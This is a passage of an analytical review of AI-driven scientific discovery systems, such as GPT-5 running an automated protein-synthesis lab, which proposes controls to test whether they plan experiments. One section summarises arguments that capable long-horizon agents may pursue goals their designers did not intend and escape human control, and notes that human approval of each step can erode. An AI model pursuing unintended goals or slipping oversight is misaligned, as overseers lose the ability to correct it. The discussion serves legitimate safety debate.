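*SciGame* (2026) takes relations from scientific sources and creates counterfactual versions of them. In its adaptive setting, the agent requests experiments and decides when it has enough evidence to answer. This decision matters because some of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested settled on a conclusion far too early.

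An agent might find the correct law without planning well, because randomly placed particles might also reveal it with enough experiments. Giving the same model the results of the same number of random experiments would show how much its own choices contributed.

### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

The experiments described so far used stored data or simulations. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA and other chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, software checked that the laboratory could make them, and robots ran the reactions. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements and designed the next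 round.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted chemical stocks to make results less variable |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding chemicals GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and lysate, gave GPT-5 web access, analysis tools and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
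| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how they scored designs |

The rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures, but the paper gives totals of 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates. OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, but they make it harder to say exactly how many attempts produced it.

The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. The team retested promising mixtures in small tubes, with four repeats each, which partly guards against choosing a mixture because of one lucky reading. However, the $698 comes from another group's published figures, so the comparison also reflects Ginkgo's improved DNA and lysate and any differences between the two laboratories.

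Chemicals other than lysate and DNA were a small part of the cost. Spending on them fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, only about an eighth of the total saving. The rest came from spending less on lysate and DNA per gram. The winning mixture used less of both, but it also produced more protein, which lowered their cost per gram, and better lysate or DNA could have raised that output. Running the earlier record-holder's recipe with Ginkgo's materials would show how much GPT-5's recipe contributed.

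GPT-5's designs changed after results came back. The lowest cost fell in every round, including round 1, which tested less than a quarter as many mixtures as round 0. If both rounds' mixtures had come from the same distribution, the lowest cost would usually have been higher in the smaller round. But the stock adjustments during round 0 may also have helped round 1, and the large improvement in round 3 coincided with several changes.

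GPT-5's notes also contain something close to look-ahead. It repeatedly suggested chemicals that the laboratory didn't have, and buying a chemical yields no information until it is used in a later experiment. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rank the suggestions, then bought those they could. Several appear in the best mixtures, and GPT-5 had proposed some of these before the team showed it the paper describing the previous record, which used similar ingredients. But people turned the notes into a purchasing plan, and nothing required GPT-5 to weigh the cost of a new chemical against the number of rounds left.

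People still prepared and loaded materials, tested the chemical stocks by hand and decided what data and tools GPT-5 received. The account of the six rounds includes no comparison with a parallel set of mixtures that GPT-5 designed without earlier results, or with a standard optimisation algorithm given the same budget. Round 0 did not use earlier results, but conditions changed too much afterwards for it to serve as the comparison. The project therefore shows that a language model can take part in a productive experimental loop, but not how much its use of the results contributed.

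### The control that would settle it

For any of these systems, one test could show whether it uses results to choose the next experiment. Every run would have the same number of experiments, computing budget and materials, and only what the system receives after each round would differ.

| Version | What comes back after each round |
|---|---|
| True | The actual results |
| Withheld | A list of the experiments already done |
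| Shuffled | Actual results, attached to the wrong experiments |
| Algorithm | The actual results, which a standard optimisation method uses to choose |

If the system does better when it sees the true results than when they are withheld, the results are helping it choose experiments. If shuffled results change its choices but true results don't improve them, the system responds to results but uses them badly. The algorithm's performance shows how much a better learner could have gained.

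For systems that report a single best result, every version should make its final selection using the true results. Otherwise, the shuffled version might lose only because it reported the wrong candidate. In the AI Scientist-v2, for example, researchers could shuffle the scores that guide the tree search, then choose each version's best finished program by its real score. They must also shuffle the results everywhere the system stores them, such as in Kosmos's world model or the statistical model inside *FGSS-BO*.

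The number of repeats depends on the size of the effect. If the number of hits varies between runs with standard deviation σ, detecting a difference of δ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version, for an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level. In Owkin's tests σ was typically about 3 hits. The observed gain of 8.9 would need only two runs of each version on a typical feature. An 8 percent gain on 20 hits, similar to those at Genentech, would need about 56. The test should also cover many different problems, because repeated runs on one problem can't show whether the result generalises.

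Researchers could also test whether a system plans ahead by telling it that it has different numbers of rounds left. If it plans ahead, it should be more likely to build a useful tool with ten rounds left than with one.

Running these comparisons on stored data is cheap. Wainrib and colleagues put the language-model cost of one ten-round search at about $1.50. In a working laboratory, withholding earlier results from the model would use up real experiments, but perhaps only a modest share of them. If GPT-5 had designed 30 of the 128 plates in Ginkgo's last round without access to any earlier results, using the same chemicals, DNA and lysate, the project could have compared designs made with and without those results.

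## The argument over whether discovery requires planning

A system that ignores its results could still make discoveries if discovery doesn't require planning. Psychologists and philosophers disagreed about whether it does long before language models existed, and AI researchers have added more arguments. Depending on the writer, "planning" can mean foreseeing which idea will work, letting results decide the next experiment, or keeping one goal through a long project.

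### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought needs no foresight. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories, quotes his claim that blind variation and selective retention are "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

A person who goes beyond existing knowledge can't know in advance which guess is right, since that would mean already having the answer. They must therefore try different guesses, most of which will be wrong. A consistent test then eliminates the bad guesses, and memory or writing preserves the good ones.

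Generate-and-rank search looks like a software version of this theory, but the resemblance depends on what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2010) distinguishes three meanings in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*. Variation is random if all guesses are equally likely, undirected if a guess's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to occur, and unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether a guess will work. Biologists who call mutations blind mean that they are undirected, but Kronfeldner argues that scientists' guesses are directed. August Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him think of the benzene molecule as a ring, and he used the same knowledge to judge the idea.

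By this standard, the co-scientist's hypotheses aren't blind either. The agents that write them receive a Meta-review critique describing the faults that reviewers keep finding, so the standards used to select hypotheses also shape how new ones are written.

Campbell later said that by "blind" he meant unjustified. Nearly all research is blind in this sense, including a carefully planned series of experiments, because there is little reason to run an experiment whose result is already known. An AI system's success therefore can't count for or against this version of the theory.

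Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defends the theory but admits that Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. He gives each idea three values between 0 and 1: the initial probability p that a person thinks of it, its final usefulness u, and the person's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. Then

$$\text{sightedness} = p\,u\,v, \qquad \text{creativity} = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

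Suppose two of Robin's drugs are equally useful, with u = 0.9. Ripasudil was an obvious follow-up to another ROCK inhibitor, so let p = 0.8 and v = 0.7. KL001 was an unlikely candidate, so let p = 0.05 and v = 0.1. With these invented values, ripasudil has a sightedness of 0.50 and a creativity of 0.05, while KL001 has a sightedness of 0.005 and a creativity of 0.77. The better a plan predicts that an idea will work, the less creative the idea is by this definition. Simonton acknowledges that the theory follows from his definition of creativity, but someone who wants a useful drug has no reason to prefer a surprising one.

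A better defence, made in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that foresight itself comes from earlier trial and error. Biologists know that a reporter cell line can be worth weeks of work because other laboratories built such lines and benefited. A language model can learn this from their papers. This may explain where foresight comes from, but a scientist or AI system still has to use it to plan experiments.

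Gabora (2013) objects to treating attempts as a batch to select from. She argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria he used to judge the next. Trial and error can still work when attempts depend on each other in this way, but only if partial successes are visible. Suppose a discovery requires five correct choices, each from 20 options. If every correct choice produces visible progress, 100 trials are enough. If only the complete set of five produces a visible effect, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations to try, and prior knowledge or planning has to narrow them down.

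### Linked search through hypotheses and experiments

The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar of Carnegie Mellon University studied discovery with a programmable toy tank. In the experiments reported in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), adults learned the tank's basic commands and then had to work out what an unfamiliar "repeat" key did. The key took a number N and made the tank repeat the last N instructions once.

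A natural first guess is that the key repeats the whole program N times. Another possibility is that it repeats the last N instructions once. Entering a single instruction followed by "repeat 1" can't distinguish these rules, because the tank carries out the instruction once more under both. With three instructions and "repeat 2", the tank would run the whole program twice more under the first rule but redo only the last two instructions under the second. A person's hypotheses thus determine which experiments are informative, and a surprising result can suggest a hypothesis the person had not considered. Klahr and Dunbar described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments, in which each search guides the other.

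*Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) reports that 19 of 20 adults found the rule. In a second study, ten adults listed every hypothesis they could think of before running any experiments. Those who hadn't listed the correct rule found it only by generalising from experimental results. This is the clearest argument against relying on generate-and-rank search, because ranking can't select a hypothesis that isn't on the list.

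Only two of 22 children found the rule, though 14 were certain they had. The children kept to one kind of explanation and didn't check new hypotheses against earlier results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because they adjusted individual experiments but never started over.

The toy-tank studies are weak evidence about discovery in general. Each experiment took moments and gave a reliable answer, and the participants knew every key they could press. Working scientists often have to invent the experiment or decide what to measure. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) addresses part of this problem by adding searches for ways to represent the data and for new kinds of experimental procedure. But the model describes human discovery and doesn't show that a machine must work the same way. Its need for feedback is also clearer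 than its need for look-ahead.

### Long projects and "wanting"

In the forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) made the stronger claim that a system able to complete long, novel projects will also behave as if it wants something.

Any long project in a complicated world runs into obstacles. A system that switches to a new target after each obstacle won't reach its original one, so a system that reliably succeeds must keep returning to some target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

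Soares adds in his post that the target may differ from the one the designers intended, which is why he considers such systems dangerous. His examples are large engineering projects and long book series with foreshadowing. Applying the argument to scientific discovery goes beyond these examples, but it is a natural step for research that takes years.

In the discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things but thought Soares overstated the connection. A task that seems to need sustained planning may break down into ordinary steps. For example, an author can foreshadow an event by deciding what will happen, writing it down and then adding hints. Kosmos similarly divides research into short tasks.

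A defender of the post answered that language models in such programs do want things, and that wanting is a matter of degree. This may be true of the whole system even if no single agent keeps a goal for long. But a person can change Kosmos's goal by editing the objective, which makes that goal less worrying than one the model acquired in training.

In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, one agent gave up on a long problem and argued that no solution existed. This fits Soares's argument fairly well, since the agent both performed poorly and lacked persistence. But it is only weak support, because the agent also had to submit a paper.

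### Explaining without pursuing goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that very capable AI agents could escape human control. They argue that a system can explain and predict without pursuing goals, and they propose building one that does only this. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

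But research involves action. A scientist could ask such a system which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, carry it out, enter the result and ask again. Neither component has a goal, but the scientist and the system together pursue one. The arrangement could still be safer than an autonomous agent, because the scientist can refuse any step. That protection weakens if people approve every suggestion automatically, or if competition pushes them to let the system order experiments directly. A review posted under Soares's argument also lists keeping humans in the loop as a way to avoid AIs that pursue long-term goals by themselves, though it also describes the economic pressure to build them.

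None of the 2025 systems tests this proposal. The co-scientist resembles it in that people choose and run every laboratory experiment. But its Elo ratings are not probabilities that hypotheses are true, and its agents do choose other actions, such as searches and revisions.

### People, program and model

In May 2026 *Nature* published a commentary titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans" alongside the papers on Robin and the co-scientist. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη*, a Greek article on the same two papers with nearly the same title, makes this case in detail. People intervened at every stage, setting the questions, judging the hypotheses, designing or carrying out experiments, checking results and correcting misinterpretations. According to the article, human involvement is a basic feature of science rather than a weakness of the technology,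 because science also depends on judgement, doubt and experience.

The description matches the published accounts, but they don't support "cannot". Two studies in which people did this work don't show that people were necessary. To find out, researchers would have to remove one human role at a time and see whether the results got worse.

Others make the same case on broader grounds. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute distinguishes "the full-blown shared practice of science" from what a computational system does. This is a fair point about science as an institution, but a machine outside that institution could still choose good experiments. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher argues that AI models can learn only from human scientists. That is roughly true of their initial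 training, but the AI Scientist-v2 also responds to results that nobody had before it ran the code.

A case from this summer shows how much a person can contribute before a run begins. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells it from a September feature in *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked the co-scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. She and her colleague Kalon Overholt first spent almost an hour correcting errors in how it framed the question. It had treated clusters of proteins as the drug instead of the target, and had treated all such clusters as activating genes, though some do the opposite.

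Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107. The remaining strategy was to stick the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Overholt said the team had never thought of anything like it. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory tries to dissolve the clusters instead. The system came up with the idea, but without the hour of correction all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem.

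Weeks later Pertl repeated the request, this time limited to the time and budget of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. It evidently took the limits into account. A good planner might also have looked for a cheap first experiment, if one exists, to show whether the expensive idea was worth further funding.

The builders of these tools don't necessarily disagree with the commentary. Vivek Natarajan, who helped build the co-scientist, calls it a collaborator, according to Infobae. The article warns that recognising a mistaken premise takes years of laboratory experience, and that students may get less of it as AI takes over their tasks.

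Dividing the credit for planning among people, program and model is harder than listing what each did. Researchers could try changing one part while keeping the others the same, for example by drawing the finalists at random from the top 30, running the program's steps in a different order, or substituting a weaker model. But the contributions may depend on one another. If Pertl's project fails without her correction and also fails without the model, each appears to deserve all the credit, and no split between them is obviously right.

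Planning inside the model is the hardest kind to detect. A language model asked for ten new tasks may compare several sequences of experiments before it answers, even if the program has no component called a planner. By contrast, the component Google calls an "adaptive planner" mainly allocates computing time. The model's written reasoning is only partial evidence, since a model can write a plan and ignore it, or choose well without writing one. Comparing its choices under different conditions, such as with one round left and with ten, gives better evidence.

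### Easy discoveries and hard ones

The results from 2025 may be too modest to show which position is right. If a system that plans and one that doesn't would each find a useful drug 60 percent of the time, we can't use a success to tell which kind we have. Drug repurposing is close to this case, because testing an existing drug on cells takes little preparation. A lack of visible planning also doesn't show that a system can't plan, since it may not plan on a task where planning wouldn't help.

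Many of these projects also aimed to produce an effect, which can be easier than explaining one. Dunbar and Klahr cite earlier studies in which children, and sometimes adults, confused the two goals and tried to produce an effect when they should have been looking for its cause. The Robin project's goal was to produce an effect, and a drug that increases phagocytosis is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Finding out why would require experiments that separate rival explanations.

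The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that success on easier problems will carry over to harder ones. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, where they have clean data or fixed rules. He recalls BACON, a program that people in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. People had done the different job of collecting observations and separating them from noise.

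Kosmos's record gives this argument some support. Kosmos reproduced several findings from data that scientists had prepared, but it made serious mistakes when Gulluoglu and colleagues had it find its own data. Better models may learn to find and check data, however, so one system's failure can't establish Collins's claim that a machine outside the community of scientists can never make a genuine discovery.
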